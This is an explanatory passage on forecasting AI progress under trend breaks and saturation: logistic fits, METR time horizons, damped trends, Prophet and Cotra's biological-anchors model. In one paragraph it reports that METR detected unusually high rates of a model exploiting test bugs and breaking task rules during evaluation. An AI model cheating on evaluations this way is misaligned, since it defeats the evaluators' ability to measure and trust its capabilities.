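| 1.5 years after the break | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus one year before | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| All 7.5 years | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The data after the break alone gives a 95% interval for the slope of about −0.2 to 1.0 OOM a year, which includes both a shrinking frontier and almost tenfold annual growth. The full record gives a narrow interval around 0.67, far from the true value of 0.4. Adding one year of earlier data to the data after the break gives a better estimate than either, even though the earlier data follows a trend that no longer holds.

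In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) proved that including some data from before a break can improve forecasts in a broad class of regression models. This helps most when the break is small, when there is little data after it, and when the noise has increased since. But the best amount of earlier data to include depends on the date and size of the break, which are hard to estimate when the break is small or recent.

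They therefore compared several practical methods in simulations. One was to estimate the break date and discard everything before it. Another was to average forecasts made from many starting dates, without estimating a break. The table shows the mean squared forecast error relative to using the full record, in simulations with 100 observations and a break in the middle.

| Method | No break | Small break | Large break |
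|---|---|---|---|
| Discard data before the estimated break | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Average over starting dates | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Discarding the old data works better after a large break, because the break's date is easier to find. Averaging has a slight advantage after a small break, and it makes forecasts only about 3% worse if there was no break. Hansen prefers to split the data at the estimated break, since more complicated methods seem to gain little. But a forecaster with 10 or 15 models since a suspected break will rarely know its date well, which favours averaging.

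The choice of period also affects safety rules that refer to a trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a threshold for models that make AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. It proposes measuring progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index and fitting a line to each company's past scores. The threshold is 30 points a year if the baseline is the rate for models without reasoning, 6 points a year, and 70 if the baseline is the rate since reasoning models appeared, 14 points a year.

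All the window methods that Pesaran and Timmermann compare assume that no new break occurs in the forecast period. This assumption is harder to defend when the forecast extends several years ahead.

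## Can a logistic curve fitted to early growth say when growth will end?

A line with a bend can describe a slowdown only after it has begun. A logistic curve always levels off, so fitting one to a growing series gives a ceiling and a date for the inflection point even if growth hasn't slowed. How reliable those two estimates are depends mostly on how close the series already is to its ceiling.

### The logistic equation

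The curve solves the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the quantity, y′ is its rate of increase, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As y rises, the term shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when y is half of L.

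The proportional growth rate, y′/y, equals k(1 − y/L). It is still 90% of its starting value when y is a tenth of the ceiling. Rearranging the solution gives the time left until the inflection point:

t₀ − t = ln(L/y − 1) / k

For a series that starts out growing by a factor of 5 a year, k is ln 5, or about 1.61 per year. At a tenth of the ceiling, the time left until the inflection point is ln 9 / 1.61, or about 1.4 years. For algorithmic efficiency, with a central estimate of 2.7 times a year, it would be 2.2 years. The table follows the faster series up to its inflection point.

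| Share of the ceiling | Current pace of growth | Time to the inflection point | Shortfall from the original exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 times a year | 2.9 years | 1% |
| 10% | 4.3 times a year | 1.4 years | 10% |
| 25% | 3.3 times a year | 8 months | 25% |
| 50% | 2.2 times a year | none | 50% |

A pace of 4.3 times a year is inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6 for frontier language models, so training compute could be at a tenth of its ceiling now without contradicting that estimate. Even at the inflection point, compute would be 0.3 OOM below the old exponential, which is less than the 0.5 OOM scatter of single models around the trend assumed in the detection example above.

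The inflection point also falls close to the date when the original exponential would have reached the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10^29 FLOP and growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4, both dates are in October 2028. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by 17 months. So a forecaster can't date the end of acceleration without some idea of the ceiling, and early data contain very little information about it.

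### How little the ceiling affects early data

If two logistic curves share the same early exponential path but one has twice the ceiling, the higher curve is only 0.5% above the lower one when the lower one reaches 1% of its ceiling. The gap grows to 5% when the lower curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and to a third at its inflection point.

If models scatter around the curve with standard deviation σ, data on n of them are enough to distinguish two possible ceilings at roughly the 5% significance level when the gap between the two curves is at least 2σ/√n. With a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude and one ceiling twice the other, this takes about 2,000 models when the series is at a tenth of the lower ceiling, which is more than half of those in Epoch AI's database. At the lower curve's inflection point, it takes 64. Both figures assume the forecaster already knows the early path exactly.

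*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern for S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, in general. It cites work by Daly and colleagues on Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the probability of the data depends on a parameter. In a sigmoid growth model, early observations are sensitive to k and largely insensitive to L. After the inflection point, new data help to determine L but not k.

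In the simulation in Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the forecaster already knows that the true curve is logistic. Cook drew 16 points from a curve with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Standard fitting software failed to find a solution with data from time −5 to −2, and failed again with data up to the inflection point. With data up to time 2, when the curve has reached 88% of its ceiling, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to time 3, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

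The software still did not converge when given more points from the same early stretch. A reader of Cook's post tried a Bayesian fit with 10,000 observations from the left tail. It estimated the growth rate well (90% interval 0.91 to 1.01, true value 1) but the ceiling and inflection date poorly, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point produces nearly the same early curve.

### Ceilings that leave no trace

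Without any noise, three observations are enough to fix k, L and t₀, as long as the curve really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues drop that assumption. They write the growth equation as

y′ = k · H(y) · y

where H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. For a logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − y/L, so the damping increases steadily from the start. But growth may have no brake until it is well advanced. In one of their examples, H(y) is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L, which means that growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that.

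With this kind of damping, ceilings of 10^29 and 10^31 FLOP would produce identical records until compute reached 5×10^28 FLOP, so nobody could tell them apart from earlier data, however plentiful and precise. The same identifiability problem arises with a future break, and it is quite plausible for training compute. Developers may not slow down, for example, until they run short of electricity.

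The forum post that preceded the paper, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, points out that early and late damping can have different causes. The first people to adopt a technology may behave differently from the majority who decide how far it spreads, so the early figures carry no information about the final level. Sandberg and colleagues show this with two simulated epidemics in a population with a small group and a large one. In the first epidemic, 80% of the large group is immune, while in the second no one in that group is immune but its members take ten days to become infectious. With suitable values for the small group, the two case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverge sharply.

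A forecaster can always get an end date by assuming a logistic curve, but the precision of that date comes from the assumption. The Gompertz curve, another common S-shaped curve, has its inflection point at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%. If a series has just passed its inflection point at a level of 100, a logistic curve puts the ceiling at 200 and a Gompertz curve puts it at 272. A forecaster can't reliably choose between the two by comparing how well they fit. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study in which Meade and Islam simulated series from known curves and found that measures of fit alone were an inadequate guide to which curve had produced the data.

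### Why fits put the inflection point near the present

Early fits also tend to place the inflection point too close to the date of the forecast. This puts the ceiling at about twice the current level, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as it grew, the estimated inflection date kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real inflection point arrived.

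The ceilings reported in forecasts are likely to be too low, partly because a distant ceiling barely changes the observed part of the curve. If random errors make the latest observations slightly low, only a nearby ceiling can reproduce the dip. If the errors make them slightly high, the best fit has no ceiling or the software fails, and an analyst may well not report the result.

Forecasts of COVID-19 show how large the error can be. One paper from July 2020 predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021, there had been at least ten times as many cases. Forecasters of oil production and solar power have also announced limits too early.

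The 2021 paper measures the bias in a small simulation. The true curve had a growth rate k of 1, a ceiling L of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. Each trial used five observations, at times −5 to −1, with random errors of standard deviation 0.05. By the last observation the curve had reached 27% of its ceiling, and its first three values were smaller than a typical error. The team estimated L by Bayesian updating, with a prior that treated all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely. Over 500 trials, the mean estimate of L was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when the team supplied the true value of k.

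The paper presents this as evidence that knowing more about the process improves the forecast, but the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The prior for L already had a mean of 1, the correct answer, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have got the ceiling exactly right. The standard deviation of the estimates was also higher when the growth rate k was known, at 0.19 instead of 0.14. If those figures describe the spread between trials, the typical error of one estimate, including the bias, was about 0.18 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known, so knowing k removed most of the bias but did not make a single forecast more accurate.

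The simplest remedy in the paper is not to forecast with fitted sigmoids at all. For people who have to make decisions anyway, the team recommends using as much outside knowledge of the process as possible. Without such knowledge, they suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think strong damping sets in very early. Theodore Modis, a long-time user of such curves, proposed fitting the series several times with different weights on the observations and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from the fit that gives the most weight to recent data.

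Estimates of the inflection date can also serve as a lower bound, but a forecaster learns from this only that the inflection point may still be ahead. Another rule of thumb, from work on COVID-19, is that forecasts become reliable once the series has passed a third of its ceiling, but the forecaster needs to know the ceiling already to apply it.

### A logistic fit to METR's time horizon

These warnings have been publicly tested on AI data since early 2026. The test concerns METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it fits an exponential trend because it had seen no evidence of slowing, and because small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings when only the left side of a logistic curve is available.

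In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had fitted the same type of curve to its earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

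The implied ceiling is twice the curve's level at the inflection point. The forum user tdko lists METR's results from that period as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling is roughly 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours. GPT-5, released in August, reached 137 minutes.

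Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had evaluated the curve on the same data they used to fit it. They did not offer it as a rigorous forecast and mainly wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They considered continued exponential growth plausible, and thought that the data alone could not, in general, rule out either exponential or logistic growth.

They therefore added an argument about the causes of progress. In a separate model, a system's time horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a factor for its reasoning ability, and each follows its own logistic curve. Because the components multiply, the total's growth rate is the sum of theirs. Each component that levels off stops contributing, and progress stops once they have all levelled off. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

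This version explains how a series of S-curves can look like one long exponential, and the shift from propellers to jet engines is a precedent. But its plateau depends on the number of components, which Ge and colleagues fixed at two. If developers find another source of improvement as large as reasoning, growth will continue. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that only knowledge of the field can settle whether that will happen.

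*Position*, the later version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, has a firmer subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed and the caveat that the paper does not give a rigorous forecast. It also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Minutes or logarithms

The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots, the logistic curve typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. The logistic curve's advantage depends on measuring the error in minutes. Ge and colleagues themselves say the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise the squared error in minutes, while METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon.

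The choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose one model has a horizon of 1 minute and another has a horizon of 137 minutes. Curve A predicts 10 minutes for the weaker model and 137 minutes for the stronger one. Curve B is 20% too high for both.

| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 10 and 137 minutes | 1.2 and 164 minutes |
| Sum of squared errors in minutes | 81 | 751 |
| Sum of squared errors in OOM | 1.00 | 0.01 |

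Curve A fits much better when errors are measured in minutes, even though it is off by a factor of ten for the weaker model. Curve B is far better on a logarithmic scale.

In METR's data, squared error in minutes therefore gives almost all the weight to the last few models. Eight of the 15 came out between September 2024 and November 2025, and their horizons rise in roughly a straight line when plotted in minutes. The middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight, so it fits these models well, but the curve then fits the earlier years poorly. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon rose at a rate of about 145 minutes a year. A logistic curve rises by kL/4 a year at its inflection point, so with a ceiling of 205 minutes, k must be about 2.8, which means early growth of roughly 16 times a year. Extended back to February 2019, such a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of a tiny fraction of a second, which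 is less time than a human needs for any task, but the error is so small in minutes that it hardly affects the fit.

METR's uncertainty grows with the horizon, and its confidence intervals for recent models span many hours. This favours measuring the error in logarithms, because squared error in minutes suits measurements that are all accurate to within about the same number of minutes. There is still a case for giving recent models extra weight, as Modis recommended, because their results contain most of the information about a slowdown. But he combined this with choosing the highest of several estimated ceilings, which would have guarded against a figure as low as 3.4 hours.

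### What later models showed

METR had already measured a model above the implied ceiling when the paper came out. Seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, it published a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

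| Model | METR's result published | Time horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 4.7 |
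| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | | about 12 |

The interval for Mythos comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which also reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but even the lower end of the interval is well above 3.4 hours for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos.

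The last row comes from a new set of tasks in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of these tasks take much longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons* gave early in 2026. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, and the models did much worse on tasks that require judgement and can't be checked automatically.

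Errors in METR's method don't seem to explain the gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, far too little to close it. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But an error that applied to all the tasks would shift the fitted ceiling by the same factor and leave the gap unchanged. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

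Errors that grow with task length would be more serious, because they could bend the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ surprisingly little in difficulty for AI, so models could move through that range quickly. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. The increase in time horizon from GPT-5's two hours to Opus 4.6's twelve was therefore probably a real gain in ability.

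Cheating by the models also affects the measurements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to exploit bugs in the tests or break a task's rules. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

The exponential forecasts were also too low, but by much less. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about twice what the long-run trend implied and about twelve times the logistic ceiling.

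These results rule out that particular ceiling, but the case against the multiplicative model is less clear because its second inflection point was due only in June 2026. The reported doubling time shows no slowdown since then, but a few months of noisy results probably wouldn't reveal one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the episode as its main example of people expecting a plateau too early. It accepts that all exponential growth must end eventually, but objects to assuming that the end is near whenever someone fits a curve.

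### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data that avoids choosing one curve in advance. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Here the AI models are the test-takers and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, but tasks that take the same time can differ in difficulty.

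The analysis then fits four trends in ability over time. Because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, a linear trend means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic trend means growth speeds up. A power-law trend can bend either way, and here it bent upwards. The saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability, whereas the curve of Ge and colleagues is logistic in the horizon itself.

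All four models fitted the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting observations left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate, but their forecasts were very different. The table gives the mean date at which each forecast reaches a horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some forecasters treat the 125-year level as a marker for an AI that can fully automate coding.

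| Trend in ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

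The linear and quadratic trends give dates ten months apart for the nearer threshold and two and a half years apart for the farther one. Each interval reflects only the uncertainty within one type of curve, so none includes the possibility that the threshold is never reached. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

The main analysis used only METR's newer data. One commenter expected the longer record, which goes back to GPT-2, to favour the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law. When the analysis was repeated with all the data, the scores differed by even less, at most about 3 points. Adding the older models revealed a kink that no smooth curve fitted well. The longer record therefore showed that the growth rate had changed in the past, but not which way it would go next.

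The same analysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. After fitting, the probability distribution for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data had added almost nothing. The same check works for an estimated ceiling. If the estimate after fitting looks like the prior, or moves whenever the prior moves, it is an assumption and should be labeled as one in the forecast.

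### When a logistic fit works

Logistic fits are much more reliable once growth has passed the inflection point, because the data then include the slowdown, which helps in estimating the ceiling. In Cook's simulation, the estimates became usable only with data from well beyond the midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues similarly report that epidemic fits become reliable after the peak in new cases, and that logistic curves described China's COVID-19 outbreaks well in retrospect. If there is good reason to think that the second half of the curve mirrors the first, data up to the inflection point can be enough to estimate the rest.

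A logistic fit can also work early if the ceiling is known from other evidence. The share of households with a telephone cannot exceed 100%, for example. With L fixed, the equation becomes

ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

The left side can be calculated directly from the data and rises in a straight line over time. Ordinary regression then estimates k and t₀ about as precisely as it estimates any other straight-line trend.

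The way growth slows affects the forecast dates, but less than the ceiling does. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends drawing the pure exponential first and then judging how far the real curve will lag behind it. With a known ceiling of 10^29 FLOP and growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4, a logistic curve reaches half the ceiling, its inflection point, in October 2028 and 90% of it in March 2030. If growth instead stays exponential up to half the ceiling and then slows in the way described earlier, the dates are May 2028 and January 2029. The choice of damping function thus shifts the inflection date by five months and the 90% date by about 14 months, while a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts all of these dates by about 17 months.

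## How do saturation-aware models build a slowdown into a forecast?

A forecaster can build in a slowdown as a fading growth rate, a fixed ceiling, a range of possible ceilings or random future breaks in the trend. Applying these different assumptions to the same data can produce forecast dates many years apart.

### A growth rate that fades

A damped trend multiplies each future step of growth by a constant φ (phi) below 1. The method is standard in business forecasting and has done well in forecasting competitions. If y is the logarithm of compute today (base 10) and g is its growth over the past year, the forecast for h years ahead is

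y + g(φ + φ² + … + φ^h) = y + gφ(1 − φ^h) / (1 − φ)

Because φ^h shrinks towards zero, total further growth can never exceed gφ / (1 − φ). With g = 0.7 OOM and φ = 0.9 a year, the limit is 6.3 OOM. Growth is 0.63 OOM in the first year, 0.57 in the second and 0.24 in the tenth, which is still a rise in compute by a factor of about 1.8 that year.

The table starts from Grok 4 and varies φ.

| φ per year | Growth in the fifth year | Further growth allowed | Implied ceiling | Reaches 10^29 FLOP |
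|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 5 times | unlimited | none | October 2028 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 times | 13.3 OOM | 10^40 FLOP | March 2029 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 times | 6.3 OOM | 10^33 FLOP | October 2029 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 2.8 OOM | 3×10^29 FLOP | April 2033 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 times | 1.6 OOM | 2×10^28 FLOP | never |

Few people have an intuition for whether φ should be 0.9 or 0.8, but the implied ceilings differ by a factor of over 3,000. Calculating the ceiling first helps readers judge whether to trust the forecast date.

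In a damped trend, growth starts to fade in the first year of the forecast and keeps fading at the same pace, with no break date, even if the past data show no slowdown. Damping also magnifies the effect that an error in the current growth rate has on forecast dates. Epoch AI excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, from its frontier trend as outliers. With them included, the best fit shows a slowdown in 2018 and growth of only 3.3 times a year since. This lower rate delays the forecast date for reaching 10^29 FLOP by 14 months without damping, to December 2029, and by 26 months with damping at φ = 0.9, to December 2031.

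Algorithmic efficiency initially grows about 2.7 times a year, and φ = 0.9 limits its further gain to 3.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 7,600.

### A ceiling supplied by the forecaster

The forecaster can instead fix the ceiling L and let the data determine the growth rate. The forecast then depends on the type of curve as well. On a logistic curve, growth barely slows until the series is close to the ceiling. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithmic distance that remains:

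y′ = c · ln(L/y) · y

Here y is compute and c is a constant. Each year the series covers the same fraction of the orders of magnitude left below its ceiling. A damped trend in the logarithm of compute does the same (a tenth of the remaining distance each year when φ is 0.9), so it is a Gompertz curve in compute.

Suppose the forecaster sets the ceiling at 10^31 FLOP and growth at Grok 4's release was 5 times a year.

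| Curve | Reaches 10^29 FLOP | Reaches half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no ceiling | October 2028 | March 2031 |
| Logistic | October 2028 | September 2031 |
| Gompertz | March 2030 | November 2041 |

The logistic curve reaches 10^29 FLOP two days after the exponential. The Gompertz curve takes 17 months longer, and it reaches half the ceiling ten years after the logistic does. The shape mattered less than the ceiling in the earlier comparison of damping functions, but both of those curves slow down late. If growth may already be slowing, knowing the ceiling exactly is not enough to predict when compute will reach a given level.

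### A prior on the ceiling

A forecaster who is unsure of the ceiling can give it a prior distribution instead of a single value. The forecast then reflects that uncertainty, but early data hardly change the prior.

Suppose growth is logistic, the ceiling is either 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP, and the forecaster knows the early exponential path. When that path reaches 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly Grok 4's level, the curve with the lower ceiling is only about 0.02 OOM below the other. Twenty models with a scatter of 0.5 OOM, averaging exactly the level of the higher curve, would raise the odds of the higher ceiling by a factor of just 1.02 (exp(20 × 0.021² / (2 × 0.5²))). By May 2027 the gap would be 0.3 OOM, and another 20 models averaging the level of the higher curve would raise the odds by a factor of 34. The table shows how this evidence affects two forecasters who start with opposite views.

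| | Chance of the lower ceiling at the start | After 20 models near 5×10^26 FLOP | After 20 more near 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80% | 79.7% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 19.7% | 0.7% |

After 20 models, the two still disagree almost as much as they did at the start. The first gives a 10^29 FLOP run about a 20% chance of ever happening and the second about 80%, and nearly all of that difference comes from their priors. Early data can only rule out ceilings below the levels that models have already reached.

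### Random future breaks in Prophet

*Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017) describes Prophet, a free forecasting program the pair wrote at Facebook for analysts without training in time series. Prophet splits a series into a trend, seasonal cycles, holiday effects and noise. The trend can be piecewise linear or logistic.

For a logistic trend, the analyst supplies the ceiling, which Taylor and Letham call the capacity and write as C(t) because it can change over time. In their example, the number of people with internet access in an area limits the number of Facebook users there. The growth rate can change at a set of dates called changepoints. The analyst can choose these from known events, such as product launches, or give the program many candidates, perhaps one a month. Each change in the rate has a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, so most of the candidate changes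 come out very small.

Prophet's central forecast keeps the last growth rate constant. To estimate uncertainty, Prophet simulates further rate changes. If the record had S changepoints among T observations, each future period has a probability S/T of another changepoint. Prophet draws the size of each change from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, whose scale λ is the average absolute size of the past changes. Taylor and Letham call the assumption that the future will resemble the past in this way "fairly strong", and do not expect the intervals to be exactly right.

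Centring changes in the growth rate on zero doesn't suit a forecaster who expects a slowdown, because it makes a rise as likely as a fall of the same size. More frequent or larger changes therefore widen the range of outcomes without lowering its middle. The direction of past changes also has no effect on the forecast. The largest break in training compute, around 2010, raised growth by almost 0.5 OOM a year, but a forecast that included another change of that size would make a fall as likely as a rise.

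The simulated breaks can even raise the average forecast. Suppose compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, and a break is equally likely to raise or lower that rate by 0.3 OOM a year. Three years after the break, compute is 0.9 OOM above or below the old trend, which is about eight times or one-eighth of the trend value. The average of the logarithms is still on the old trend, but the average number of FLOP is about four times the trend value.

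In Prophet, a forecaster who believes growth will slow has to express that through the capacity. A forecaster who writes a similar simulation can instead centre the growth-rate changes below zero, say at −0.1 OOM a year, but the past frequency and size of breaks provide no basis for that figure.

### Cotra's 2020 forecast

One of the most influential AI forecasts used ceilings of this kind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave a probability distribution for the compute needed, based on six comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic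 progress to find when that much compute would be affordable.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out assumptions under which the price of compute halves every 2.5 years from 2025 to 2100. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. Growth then slows until spending reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, after which spending rises with GDP at 3% a year. Algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a cap on the total gain. Most of the slowdown in spending therefore comes after 2040, and the 1% limit determines its timing.

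Hadshar also ran Cotra's model with inputs from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About 30 of its superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, had answered similar questions.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of spending after that | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
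| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time of spending made the most difference. The comparison is rough because the tournament's questions differed from Cotra's inputs. For example, the tournament's questions about algorithms covered only image classification.

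In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040. She had based her hardware prices on Nvidia's V100 chip, but its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful. Large companies also paid only a half to a third of the rental prices she had used, and developers got about half of a chip's top speed, not a third. Together, these corrections meant that a dollar bought 6 to 14 times as much compute as she had assumed. In the other direction, she lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion training run by 2025.

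### How Cotra's near-term inputs turned out

Cotra's spending forecast was much closer than the superforecasters'. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would cost about $490 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. This is half of her forecast for 2025 and 14 times the superforecasters' forecast for 2024.

The evidence on hardware prices is less clear. Using an Epoch AI estimate from 2023, Hadshar found that both forecasts were already wrong and that Cotra's would prove more accurate. But in its own forecast that year, Epoch AI used 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar, about a tenth of what Cotra expected for 2025. How accurate the forecasts look depends on the prices and utilisation assumed in the estimate.

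The largest error was in the forecast of algorithmic efficiency. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published in February 2026, uses John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the inputs of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. They had expected efficiency to grow by 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap. Most estimates of efficiency growth are uncertain, but even the low end of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for language models, a factor of about 1.8 a year, is well above the expected 1.3.

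Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to train image classifiers halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year. She lengthened the halving time because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, whereas progress towards transformative AI might require advances on several problems at once. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had pointed out that she also spent relatively little time on prices and spending.

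The comparison tests only Cotra's starting growth rates, because none of her ceilings had begun to matter by 2025. Her cautious starting rate for algorithms made the forecast worse. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people can, moved from 2043 to 2030.

Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had criticised the use of single values for halving times instead of distributions, which would have shown more uncertainty. Using ranges for the growth rates might have exposed the weak point early, because a small change in the rate of algorithmic progress compounds over decades.

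### Limits in the Direct Approach model

Epoch AI did use distributions in the interactive model it published in 2023. The model belongs to its Direct Approach, which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's prediction error falls as it gets larger and trains on more data. It then projects spending, hardware and algorithms year by year, and repeats the simulation many times with new values for the uncertain inputs. One function imposes the limits on spending and algorithms:

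κ(v, l) = l(1 − e^(−v/l))

Here v is the value without a limit and l is the limit. The function lowers v by 5% when v is a tenth of l, and by 37% when v equals l.

The limit on algorithmic gains has a median of 5.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) and an 80% interval of roughly 2 to 12 OOM (under 200-fold to about a trillionfold). Without the cap, efficiency growing at 0.4 OOM a year, the historical rate for computer vision, would reach the median limit in 13 years. The cap would take less than 5% off the gains during the first ten. Growth in the model therefore slows late, much like a logistic curve and unlike a damped trend, which slows from the start.

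The model limits spending on one training run to a share of gross world product, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. At the model's 2023 figure of $117 trillion, that is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Once spending is close to this limit, it can grow only as fast as the world economy, about 1.9% a year in the central case. Epoch AI also capped the gain from specialised chips at a factor of 250. The published formula takes the larger of the projected gain and 250, which would make 250 a minimum, but this is probably a misprint.

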